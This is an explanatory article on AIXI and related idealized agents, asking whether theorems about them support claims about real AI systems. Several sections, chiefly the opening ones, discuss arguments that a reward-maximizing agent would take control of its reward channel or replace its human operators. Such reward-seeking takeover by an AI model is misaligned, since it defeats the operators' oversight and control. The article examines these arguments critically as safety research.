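# Idealized-limit agents such as AIXI as a basis for claims about real AI systems

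## Ideal agents and the arguments drawn from them

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that predicts and plans as well as any agent could with unlimited computation. AIXI is incomputable, meaning that no program can calculate its choices, however long the program runs. Since at least 2011, AI safety researchers have nevertheless used theorems about AIXI and related agents to draw conclusions about existing systems and ones that people may build later. They still disagree about which of those conclusions follow.

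In one such argument, an operator watches a machine work and, after each job, types in a number that the machine receives as its reward. If the machine were AIXI, it would choose the course of action with the highest expected total reward. For a while that means doing the jobs well. But the numbers reach the machine by some physical route, and an agent that predicts the world well enough will find plans that take control of the route and send the highest number from then on. If such a plan has a higher expected total than continuing to do the jobs, AIXI carries it out. Advanced AI systems that learn from rewards might therefore do the same. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a recent version of the argument. When people send a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that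 sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

In the theory behind the argument, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a single number. The environment is everything outside the agent, including the operator and the keyboard. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every history of actions and observations. An ideal agent is one whose policy is optimal by some stated standard, with no limit on its computation. For AIXI, the standard is expected total reward.

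AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it weighs hypotheses, each of which is a program. Each program takes in the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards, which makes it a complete guess about how the world works. The programs run on a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and the choice of machine determines how long each program is. AIXI starts with the universal prior, which gives each program a probability before any data come in. Every extra bit of length halves this probability, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI then shifts weight towards the programs that predicted what it observes. Using this method only for prediction is called Solomonoff induction, after its inventor, Ray Solomonoff. AIXI also searches for the actions with the highest expected reward.

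In a 2015 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI, Nate Soares used this machinery to explain why reward is the weak point. He imagined an indestructible box that shows a picture, asks questions about it, scores the answers and starts again. A program could get very good at the questions by brute force, testing every hypothesis up to some length against the box's past behavior and then giving the answers with the highest predicted score. The program uses the hypotheses only to predict the score, regardless of how the score comes about, so the box has to be indestructible. If the box could be broken, the action sequence with the highest predicted score would very likely be one that opens it and sets the score to its maximum.

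### A theorem, a link and a conclusion

The reward argument starts from a theorem that AIXI or a close relative will interfere with its reward when it can and when doing so increases its expected reward. From this, the argument draws a conclusion about AI systems that companies train. That step needs a "linking assumption" that the real system resembles the ideal agent in the respect the theorem requires, and no proof about AIXI can establish this. The real system must meet three conditions, though it does not have to enumerate programs. It must choose its actions for the sake of future reward, look far enough ahead for a takeover to be worthwhile, and predict well enough to find one. Someone can consistently accept the theorem and deny that a real system meets any one of these three conditions.

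Other arguments from ideal agents have the same structure, as do arguments from theorems about what happens as data or computation grow without bound. Advocates do not always state the link, but some now do. AIXI Labs, a safety organization that Cole Wyeth and colleagues announced in July 2026, bases its program on the belief that long-horizon agents trained by reward "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they grow more powerful. The founders add that this claim needs more rigor and that they are unsure how closely the agents converge. A commenter on the announcement found it plausible that one can, in theory, define a sequence of agents that approaches something like AIXI, but saw little reason to expect that systems trained by the popular methods will approach AIXI as they improve.

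### Four uses, four strengths of link

How much resemblance the link has to assert depends on what someone wants from the theorem.

The least demanding use of ideal agents is to find problems worth studying. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, cite Daniel Dewey's 2011 result that an AIXI-like agent that depends on human users for its reward will seek to replace them with a mechanism that provides it more reliably. Dewey responded by proposing value learners, agents that treat people's preferences as unknown and learn them from evidence. This use requires only that real systems might have the same problem, and if they don't, the loss is some researchers' time.

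AIXI can set an upper limit on the capability of real machines without resembling them. If no agent can collect more expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with the universal prior's weights, then no machine can either, whatever its design. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AIXI in this way to bound superintelligence from above. The bound is relevant only if this average measures something people care about. A specialized system may well do better than AIXI on a narrower set of tasks, and the limit alone doesn't show how close a physical machine can come to it.

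*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI as a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven AIs. This supports a forecast that a real system will pursue reward only if the system shares whatever produces that behavior in AIXI. A trained neural network may not, since data and reward shaped it and nobody wrote down its goals. It may pursue reward, or a proxy that correlated with reward during training. Wyeth, in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, leans towards reward, because training pushes the network towards it across a very wide range of tasks, and a network that generalizes well should in the limit generalize somewhat as AIXI does. Wyeth also lists ways this could fail, such as the network learning a proxy that works until circumstances change. The forecast could still be useful despite some exceptions if the tendency appeared in most powerful systems.

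A safety guarantee proved for an ideal agent carries over to a real system only if the link between the two holds in every situation the system meets, including untested ones, and keeps the gap between them small enough to preserve the guaranteed property. Wyeth concedes that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, if at all. The guarantees with some hope of transferring are therefore those that tolerate constant factors, and Wyeth thinks such factors would probably be enough to spoil an attempt to give a system human values.

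An anonymous reviewer of MIRI's work gave a concrete example of the difficulty, which Soares (2016) reprinted and answered in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. The reviewer considered an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and is sure to respect certain logical patterns eventually. The algorithm can still be certain of something it has not proved, as long as more computation would correct the mistake. A bounded agent, one with finite time and memory, may act before the correction arrives. Soares did not defend the result as a guarantee. Soares said the purpose was to use simple mathematical models to fill the most basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, which makes the work part of the search for problems.

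### Devices nobody can build yet

Muehlhauser and Hibbard defend the method by comparing it with physics. In 1959 Richard Feynman pointed out that known physical law allows someone to write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, although no laboratory could yet do it. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. Eric Drexler called work like Feynman's, which finds the limits of devices before anyone can make them, exploratory engineering. Muehlhauser and Hibbard's other examples are the theorists who studied spaceflight before Sputnik and the researchers who found algorithms and error-correction techniques for quantum computers they could not yet build.

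The comparison is loose in an important respect, because a theorem about AIXI applies only to AIXI and to agents that meet the theorem's conditions. Physical law applies to every device, so Feynman did not have to assume a particular design for the eventual printer. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that they are stretching Drexler's term and that AIXI-like models might never lead to useful designs. Their closer precedent comes from computer security, where Butler Lampson used theoretical models in 1973 to identify the confinement problem, which is how to keep a program from leaking the data it handles. Other researchers then worked on it. This is a good precedent for using theoretical models to find problems, but it gives less support to forecasts based on them.

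They also answer the complaint that AIXI is incomputable. The original definition, they write, allows for an environment that contains infinite information. If the environment contains only a finite amount, one can define variants of AIXI that a computer could in principle run, and the results they report, including Dewey's, do not depend on infinite computation. Incomputability alone therefore no longer invalidates the theorems. But a finite computation can still be infeasible. A search through all programs up to a thousand bits long is finite, and it covers more than 10^300 of them. This leaves open whether a system that can carry out only a tiny part of that search behaves like one that completes it.

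Muehlhauser and Hibbard link AIXI to future AI systems on the grounds that both have to explore the world and learn models of it. This is plausible, and the part about learning has since proved true of trained systems. But the reward argument depends on a somewhat different property, the pursuit of reward, and their claim about that is conditional. The results cover whole families of agents, including reward maximizers, but Muehlhauser and Hibbard do not show that a given future system will belong to one of these families.

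### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power

Eliezer Yudkowsky and other researchers at MIRI defended a related method under the name unbounded analysis, which asks how one would solve a problem with unlimited computing power before asking how to solve it on a real machine. Their standard example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and argued correctly that a person was hiding inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess at all, because each step in a calculating engine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from any other. Claude Shannon refuted this in a 1950 paper on computer chess. A program can list every legal move and every possible sequence of replies to the end of the game, then work backwards to the best first move. The tree of moves is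 finite, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could search the whole tree, so Shannon went on to propose searching only a few moves deep and scoring the position by counting pieces. It took several more new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

MIRI concluded that Poe lacked a concept and that faster gears would not have helped. In Soares's version of the test, the computer is the size of Jupiter, and anyone who still could not program the solution is probably missing something basic. Maximizing a reward passes the test, since the brute-force program with the box shows how to do it. Making as much diamond as possible fails, because the program would have to look inside its hypotheses and count carbon atoms, and brute-force hypotheses are opaque programs that yield only predicted observations. Soares says explicitly that nobody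 intends to run the resulting algorithms. Deep Blue did not compute the full game tree, but it did use the idea of a tree. Arbital's *AIXI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, makes the same point with an analogy to school physics, calling AIXI "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory".

Another reason to use idealized agents is that AIXI has an exact definition, so when critics pointed out that it would try to seize its reward channel, nobody could reply that they had meant something else. Chess programs also offer some support for the linking assumption. Early ones made odd moves that reflected their particular algorithms, while modern ones, to a human eye, just make good moves. Capable agents in general may also lose their quirks as they improve, so that the ideal describes them better and better. But chess favors this conclusion because every chess program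 has the same goal, which its designers set by writing in the rules of the game. The goal a trained network ends up with is part of what is in dispute.

The method's proponents also list its pitfalls. Nobody can run the code, so some errors that a working program would expose go uncaught. A simplification can also remove the part of the problem that was confusing. If a theorist studying how an agent could trust an improved successor lets the agent simulate that successor exactly, the agent has to be larger than its successor, which excludes the case of interest. A theorist can also hide the difficulty in a leftover term, for instance by having the agent add up the ordinary effects of its actions "plus" the value of any effect on its own hardware, with no method for calculating the latter. Unlimited computation is only one of the unrealistic assumptions. AIXI also sits outside its environment,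 interacts with it only through actions and observations, and has unlimited time between turns. Yudkowsky, in comments that Soares appended to the replies to reviewers, expected a workable technique to come "much later" than an unbounded solution and the complicated parts of the theory not to carry over to real AI systems.

### The case that the time is wasted

Some critics think very little from the study of idealized agents will carry over to real systems. In *New forum for MIRI research*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, one participant wrote that time spent on unbounded AIXI constructs was "probably completely wasted", because real general-purpose AI will contain no Solomonoff inductors "or anything resembling them". On this view, AIXI showed that the theory of general intelligence is easy and that all the difficulty is practical. The participant expected the first superintelligent systems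 to be a patchwork of special techniques, and also disputed the history, arguing that Charles Babbage designed a general computing machine nearly a century before Alan Turing supplied the theory.

A researcher who worked with MIRI answered with a distinction from software engineering between what a component does and how it does it. One can design a safe agent around Solomonoff induction, then ask whether a practical method such as deep learning predicts well enough to replace it. This is a fair answer for prediction, since one can measure how well a network predicts. It is a weaker answer for claims about goals, because one cannot tell from a good prediction score what a system will use its predictions for.

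Another anonymous reviewer raised a milder form of the objection, expecting real agents to be heuristic reasoners to which foundational problems in logic may not apply. Soares replied that if the heuristics approximate something that would not work, they probably will not work well either. This reply applies only if the heuristics do approximate the ideal in question, which the critics deny. Approximations can also fail even when the ideal they approximate would work.

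Current methods of building AI have made the objection more specific. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that AIXI natively models only agents that maximize an external reward, while developers train leading systems mainly to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), with reward in an important but secondary role. The paper therefore extends AIXI to other goals. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth judges many of the standing criticisms "roughly correct but insufficiently formal", and argues that a precise account of where AIXI fails as a model would teach us something about the systems it fails to describe. This does not settle a commenter's objection there that proofs about one computable approximation of AIXI don't apply to another until someone proves further theorems.

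## How AIXI is defined and what has been proved about it

AIXI's definition fits on one line. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version, in which the agent lives for m steps and chooses its action at step k by this rule:

```
aₖ := arg max  Σ   ...  max  Σ   [rₖ + ... + rₘ]  Σ  2^(−ℓ(q))
          aₖ  oₖrₖ      aₘ  oₘrₘ                  q
```

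Here a, o and r are the action, observation and reward at a step, q is a program that could be the environment, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. "Arg max" picks the action that maximizes the expression to its right. The formula is easier to follow from right to left.

The last sum runs over every program q for which the universal machine, given q and the actions a₁ to aₘ, outputs exactly the sequence o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The part of that sequence before step k is AIXI's actual history, and the rest is one possible future. Each such program adds 2^(−ℓ(q)), its weight under the universal prior. AIXI therefore learns by permanently excluding any program that gets an observation or reward wrong, while the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because Hutter represents them as mixtures of deterministic programs.

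AIXI maximizes the quantity in square brackets, which is the total reward from now until step m. Much of the later work replaces the fixed lifetime with discounting, so that more distant rewards count for less. The choice of horizon can decide which agent is better. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, compares an agent that earns 0.5 at every step with one that earns 0.1 for 90 steps, while it looks for something better, and 1 at every step after that. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 50 to 19, and after 1,000 steps the second leads by 919 to 500. If the weight on reward is multiplied by a fixed factor at each step, the second agent comes out ahead only when that factor is above about 0.991.

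The alternating max and Σ signs express AIXI's planning. Each Σ averages over the environment's possible responses, using the weights of the programs that fit, and each max assumes that AIXI will pick the best action once it has seen the response. The signs have to alternate because a later action can depend on earlier observations. A chess program searches its game tree similarly, but it assumes the opponent will make the best reply, whereas AIXI averages over possible responses.

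### A choice between two actions

Suppose that only two programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 6. (In a real case, infinitely many would.) Action A gives a reward of 0 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer one, while action B gives 0.2 under both. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/64, or 8/9 and 1/9 when scaled to add up to 1. With one step left, A's expected reward is 1/9, or about 0.11, which is less than B's 0.2, so AIXI picks B.

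On another universal machine, programs for the same two environments might be 5 and 4 bits long. The scaled weights are then 1/3 and 2/3, so A has an expected reward of 0.67 and AIXI picks A, even though the environments, history and rewards have not changed.

A longer lifetime also changes AIXI's choice. On the first machine, trying A once reveals which program is the true one. If A gives a reward of 1, AIXI can choose it at every later step. If A gives 0, AIXI has missed the 0.2 it would have got from B and can go back to B. With two steps left, trying A first and staying with B have the same expected total reward. With three, trying A first has an expected total of 0.69, against 0.60 for staying with B, so AIXI tries A. AIXI explores when, under its prior, the information is expected to add more reward later than exploring gives up now, and nothing else in the formula makes it explore.

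### What the optimality claims say

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) called the theory of AIXI parameter-free and argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". These claims are based on several exact statements, which use the value V(π, ν) and the weight w(ν). V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w(ν) is the weight that the universal prior gives to ν.

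AIXI is defined as the policy π that maximizes the sum of w(ν)V(π, ν) over all computable environments ν, where w(ν) is the prior weight of ν and V(π, ν) is the expected reward of π in ν. It is therefore true by definition that no policy has a higher expected reward under that prior.

Legg and Hutter turned the same sum into a measure of intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score of a policy π is Υ(π) = Σ w(ν)V(π, ν), which is meant to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Every policy scores strictly between 0 and 1, because some computable environments always give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, and others never give any. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Genewein and colleagues use this score as an upper bound on superintelligence.

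Pareto optimality seems to depend less on the prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property.

An agent is self-optimizing in a class of environments if, given enough time, it performs as well as an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimizing in a class, the version of AIXI restricted to that class is too. The result doesn't cover the class of all computable environments, because no policy is self-optimizing there. Legg explains why with two environments that each have two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward forever and the other to none. The doors are swapped between the environments, so an agent that doesn't know which one it is in has to guess, and no policy can choose correctly in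 both.

Legg also shows that learning can be very slow even when it succeeds. If one button among N gives a reward and the rest do nothing, a program can specify the right button in about log₂ N bits, but any general agent may have to press nearly all of them to find it. If specifying the button takes 30 bits, that is about a billion presses.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

In 2012 Hutter still expected AIXI to be optimal in other, stronger senses. He also called the theory complete because it specifies the prior, which Bayesian statistics leaves open, and he allowed "any reasonable" universal machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) withdrew most of these claims in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

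Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose some policy π is not. Then another policy does at least as well as π in every computable environment and better in at least one, so the two policies must choose different actions after some shared history. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that replays the observations and rewards of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and 0 forever if it takes any other. In this environment π earns more reward than the other policy, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even when π is not, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action.

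AIXI and a policy that never does anything are therefore both Pareto optimal. Restricting the class of environments does little to change this, because the proof uses simple environments with finitely many states.

### The dogmatic prior

The Legg-Hutter score distinguishes between policies, but it depends on the choice of universal machine. For prediction alone, changing the machine changes the number of errors by only a bounded amount. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such guarantee, because for almost any way of behaving, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI behave that way.

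The construction starts from any computable policy π and an ordinary universal prior. It adds an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The new prior puts almost all of its weight on this environment and the rest on the ordinary prior. It still gives every computable environment positive weight, so it counts as a universal prior.

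Suppose the weights, once scaled, are about 99% on the added environment and 1% on the ordinary mixture. While AIXI follows π, the two make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight between them. If AIXI departs from π, it gets 0 reward in the added environment and at most 1 under the ordinary mixture, so its expected reward is at most about 0.01. If the expected reward for following π is higher than that, following π is the only optimal action. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and they can make the threshold as low as they like by reducing the ordinary mixture's weight.

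The two-action example shows this effect if we add a 1-bit program in which B gives a reward of 0.2 per step until the agent first takes A, after which both actions give 0. The scaled weights become 32/41 for the new program, 8/41 for the 3-bit program and 1/41 for the 6-bit one. Trying A now has an expected reward of about 0.06 per step over a long life, compared with 0.2 for B. AIXI therefore takes B at every step, however long it lives, and the rewards from B never count as evidence against the new program's prediction that taking A ends all reward.

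AIXI's intelligence score depends on both its universal prior and the measure used to score it. Under a fixed measure, some universal prior brings AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. There is also a measure that gives a fixed AIXI a score of almost 0 while giving other policies almost 1. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The upper bound on machine capability still holds, but each universal machine has its own bound and its own AIXI, and one machine's AIXI can be nearly the worst agent by another machine's measure.

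The failures extend to easy tasks, such as predicting a sequence of bits for a reward of 1 per correct bit. A policy that predicts only every third bit correctly gets a third of the available reward, and an AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy does no better, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because expected losses further in the future don't affect its choices. If the agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps, an "indifference prior" can also make every action look equally good. The prior's universal machine uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's m actions. All scramblings have the same weight, so AIXI expects the same reward whichever actions it chooses.

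Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural, and the machine behind the indifference prior has no program shorter than the agent's lifetime. It is harder to find a rule that excludes the dogmatic machines. Requiring that a machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with few extra bits can still admit dogmatic machines. One with a threshold of 0.001 needs only about ten bits to simulate the ordinary machine, and if π is simple, the reverse simulation also takes few bits. The requirement also doesn't settle which machine should be the reference. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive a natural choice from how easily machines simulate one another, and found that the distribution the method needs doesn't exist.

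The theorem shows that bad universal priors exist, not that they are common among simple machines. It still matters for arguments from AIXI to real systems, because a claim that "AIXI would do X" is incomplete unless it specifies a universal machine or is proved for all of them. In the example of the operator who types in rewards, if doing the jobs honestly is a computable policy that earns enough reward, then some universal prior makes AIXI do the jobs and never touch the keyboard's wiring. Nobody would rely on this for safety, since it amounts to writing the desired behavior into the prior. But a forecast of reward-seeking needs a premise about the agent's prior as well as the premise that the agent maximizes reward.

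Even with a dogmatic prior, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. It learns to predict correctly what happens to it, but may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. A narrower agent of the same design considers only environments in which what happens next depends on the current state and action alone, and in which it can get from every state to every other. Its performance converges to the optimum if its horizon grows without limit. AIXI has no such guarantee even in those environments, because its wider set of hypotheses leaves room for a dogmatic prior.

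### Optimality through added exploration

AIXI keeps the biases of its prior because it stops exploring once exploration no longer looks worthwhile. The remedy is to make an agent explore more than is optimal under its prior, and such agents are judged by asymptotic optimality, which is defined without reference to the prior. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap between the best achievable value and its own value shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap, averaged over its life, shrinks to zero. Researchers once conjectured that AIXI was strongly asymptotically optimal, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts, but Laurent Orseau proved that it isn't.

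Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. An action that has never given reward might start to later, so the agent has to keep checking, and it loses reward by doing so. An agent that explores at random can let the probability of a check fall towards zero and still make infinitely many checks, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t.

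*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple agent of this kind. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts as if it were the true one for long enough to cover most of the discounted future reward, then updates the weights and draws again. The weight of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. If a false hypothesis predicts higher reward, the agent eventually draws that one too, acts on it and finds that the prediction is wrong. In the two-action example with the added threat, the 6-bit program has a weight of 1/41, so the agent will eventually draw it and try A, which AIXI never does.

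The theorem requires that the agent's countable class of hypotheses contain the true environment. It guarantees that the expected gap shrinks to zero but gives no rate. The agent is not strongly optimal, because in some environments it never stops making checks that lower its reward, though it makes them more and more rarely.

Leike and colleagues also bound the agent's regret, the total reward it loses relative to the best policy chosen with knowledge of the environment. Regret per step goes to zero under two further conditions. The discounting must be well behaved, with a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. The environment must also be recoverable, meaning that an agent that switches to the best policy late, after any run of mistakes, can still regain most of the value. In an environment with traps, an agent can lose a fixed share of reward forever.

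*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced an agent whose probability of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn. The agent's prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so exploration dies out, and by then the agent can predict the results of any course of action. The proof of strong asymptotic optimality covers all computable environments, provided that the agent does not become more and more farsighted as it ages.

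These guarantees compare the agent's performance only with the best it can still do from its current situation. If an agent has fallen into an inescapable trap where every action yields zero reward, its choices count as optimal because no better ones remain. An asymptotically optimal agent also has to try possible traps, because one of them might lead to a large reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a result about strongly asymptotically optimal agents in environments that offer no way to earn nearly maximal reward forever. For any given event, with probability 1, either the event happens to the agent or the agent eventually becomes unable to cause it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. A similar result holds for weakly asymptotically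 optimal agents.

AIXI acts sensibly given its prior, but the prior may be bad. Agents that overcome any prior do so by trying everything, which is tolerable in a video game that restarts but less so in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and, in the limit, performs at least as well as the mentor.

AIXI and its established relatives all model their environment explicitly, whereas most practical reinforcement learning estimates the value of actions directly from experience. The newest ideal agent, described in *A Model-Free Universal AI* by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, also estimates these values directly. It uses its history to predict the total reward that will follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. For any margin, however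 small, some choice of settings brings the agent within that margin of the optimum, in the strong sense. AIXI cannot do this for margins below a quarter of the reward scale.

The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include the true distribution of its own future rewards, which depends on how the agent behaves. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, had already constructed a large class of hypotheses that meets a condition of this kind for agents that have to predict one another. The new result weakens the objection that trained systems can't be compared with ideal agents because many of them do not plan with an explicit model of the world. But it gives no reason to think that a neural network's hypotheses contain the grain of truth.

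### Goals other than reward

All of these agents maximize a reward they receive from the environment. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to each whole history of actions and observations. AIXI then picks the policy with the highest expected utility, and the environment doesn't need to provide a reward.

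An optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference. In Wyeth and Hutter's example of a utility function that is not continuous, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first presses a button. It should press at some point, but waiting one more step always gives a slightly larger reward, so no policy is optimal.

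The extension also raises the question of how to interpret missing probability. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. The reward version conventionally treats the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies, after which it earns nothing. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next, and they study a cautious rule that assumes the worst continuation.

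The two readings can recommend different actions. In one of their examples, each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. A safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action either gives a reward of 2 or ends the output, with equal probability. If the end of output means death, the risky policy has a value of 2/3 and the safe one 1. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step, because that is the lowest reward in the example, and the risky policy has a value of 4/3. The two readings agree when the lowest possible reward is zero.

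Theorems about AIXI that rely on its pursuit of reward do not automatically apply to this wider family. These agents still use a universal mixture as their prior, so they also depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. Their utility is still a function of their actions and observations. An agent meant to make diamonds would have to judge from its observations how many there are, so it could change what it observes instead of making more diamonds.

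## Whether agents that can be built approach AIXI

Nobody can build AIXI, but engineers can build agents that search more programs and plan further ahead than earlier ones did. Even if those agents form a sequence with AIXI as its limit, the later members need not behave much like AIXI, because a limit can have properties that no member of the sequence has.

John Norton's *Approximation and Idealization* (2012) distinguishes two ways of simplifying a system. An approximation is an inexact description of the system itself. An idealization is another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the original. For a ball falling from rest through thin air, "its speed after t seconds is about gt" (where g is the acceleration due to gravity) is an approximation, while a ball falling in a vacuum, whose speed is exactly gt, is an idealization. One can always turn an idealization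 into an approximation by keeping the description and dropping the other system. The reverse is not always possible, because the limiting system may not exist or may have the wrong properties.

Norton shows such a failure by stretching a sphere of radius 1 in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid. The ratio of its surface area to its volume starts at 3. It falls to about 2.56 when the ellipsoid is twice as long as it is wide and to 2.37 when it is ten times as long, and it approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. But the ellipsoids themselves approach an infinite cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is 2. The same cylinder is a good idealization of a long capsule, a tube with rounded ends, whose ratio does approach 2. Someone would have to look at the finite shapes to know which case they were in, because the cylinder is the same in both.

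In a stranger case from physics, a finite chain of masses joined by springs conserves energy however long it is, but the equations for an infinite chain allow it to start moving spontaneously. Physicists add conditions that exclude such motions, and they know which motions to exclude because they know how finite chains behave.

Whether one system idealizes another also depends on the property in question. In Norton's example, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when studying how blocks stack, but not how they float. AIXI could likewise be a good idealization of how a powerful agent predicts but a bad one of the goals it pursues.

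### No computable predictor learns every pattern

The ideal's most important property for prediction is universality, which means that if some program generates a sequence of bits, the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the correct next bit approaches 1. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no computable predictor can do this for every such sequence. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves this in a few lines.

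For every computable predictor, meaning a program that reads the bits so far and outputs a probability for each possible next bit, there is a computable sequence that it never learns. A program can build this sequence by running the predictor at every step and choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. Such a bit always exists, since the two probabilities add up to 1. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

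The sequence can be very simple. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of a 1 by adding one to the number of 1s so far and dividing by the number of bits so far plus two. It starts at 1/2. If we break ties by choosing 1, the first bit is 1. The rule then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so we choose the less likely bit, 0. The next two probabilities are 1/2 and 3/5, so the next two bits are 1 and 0, and the sequence keeps alternating forever. A predictor that also checks for alternating bits will learn this sequence easily, but that predictor is computable too, so there is another sequence it can't learn.

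The gap between the ideal and a computable predictor can also grow without limit. Suppose a predictor's loss at each step is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct bit, so a probability of 1/2 adds one bit of loss and certainty adds none. A weighted mixture of predictors gives any sequence at least w times the probability that a member with starting weight w gives it. The mixture's total loss therefore never exceeds that member's by more than −log₂ w, however long the sequence. For a weight of 1/1024, the excess is at most ten bits. On the sequence built against it, a computable predictor's loss is at least one bit at every step, while a program that generates the sequence has no loss. The ideal mixture includes that program, so its total loss stays bounded while the computable predictor's keeps growing.

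Putnam's argument rules out a universal predictor, but not one that learns every sequence it will meet. The sequence that defeats a sophisticated predictor depends on the details of that predictor. Weather is not generated by running the predictor and reversing its predictions, but an opponent with a copy of the predictor could generate a sequence that way. The argument therefore weakens claims that a real system can learn anything learnable much more than it weakens claims that require only very good prediction.

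Defenders of AIXI reply that a program can approximate the universal prior by running more candidate programs for longer. This works fairly well for the prior itself, since each estimate is at least as close to the true value as the one before. But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, and its estimate can rise or fall as it converges. A later estimate may therefore be worse than an earlier one, and no program can calculate how long to wait for a given accuracy.

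Anyone who needs a prediction by a given time has to stop the computation at some point. Sterkenburg observes that if a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make that decision, no machine can follow the method. Giving predictors access to an incomputable device doesn't help, because the argument then applies to all predictors that use the device.

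### Approximations that may never agree

The universal prior depends on the choice of machine. For prediction, its defenders usually answer that the choice stops mattering in the long run. Each universal prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other universal prior gives it, so with probability 1 their predictions converge as data accumulate. In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth pointed out that this answer conflicts with the appeal to approximation.

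Every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case nothing guarantees that they will converge. For example, one predictor might start with even odds between a fair coin and a sequence of all 1s, and another with even odds between a fair coin and all 0s. Both then see only 1s and update correctly. After ten bits, the first predictor gives another 1 a probability above 99.9%. The second gives it 1/2 and always will, because the first 1 eliminated its only alternative to the fair coin.

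Neth argues that a defender of Solomonoff induction can appeal to convergence or to computable approximation, but not both. The defender could respond by requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences. This would restore convergence, but it assumes more about the world than that it is computable, and the universal prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. The defender could also say that the agent holds the universal prior and uses the approximation only to calculate and report it, but Neth doubts that a physical machine can hold a prior it cannot compute.

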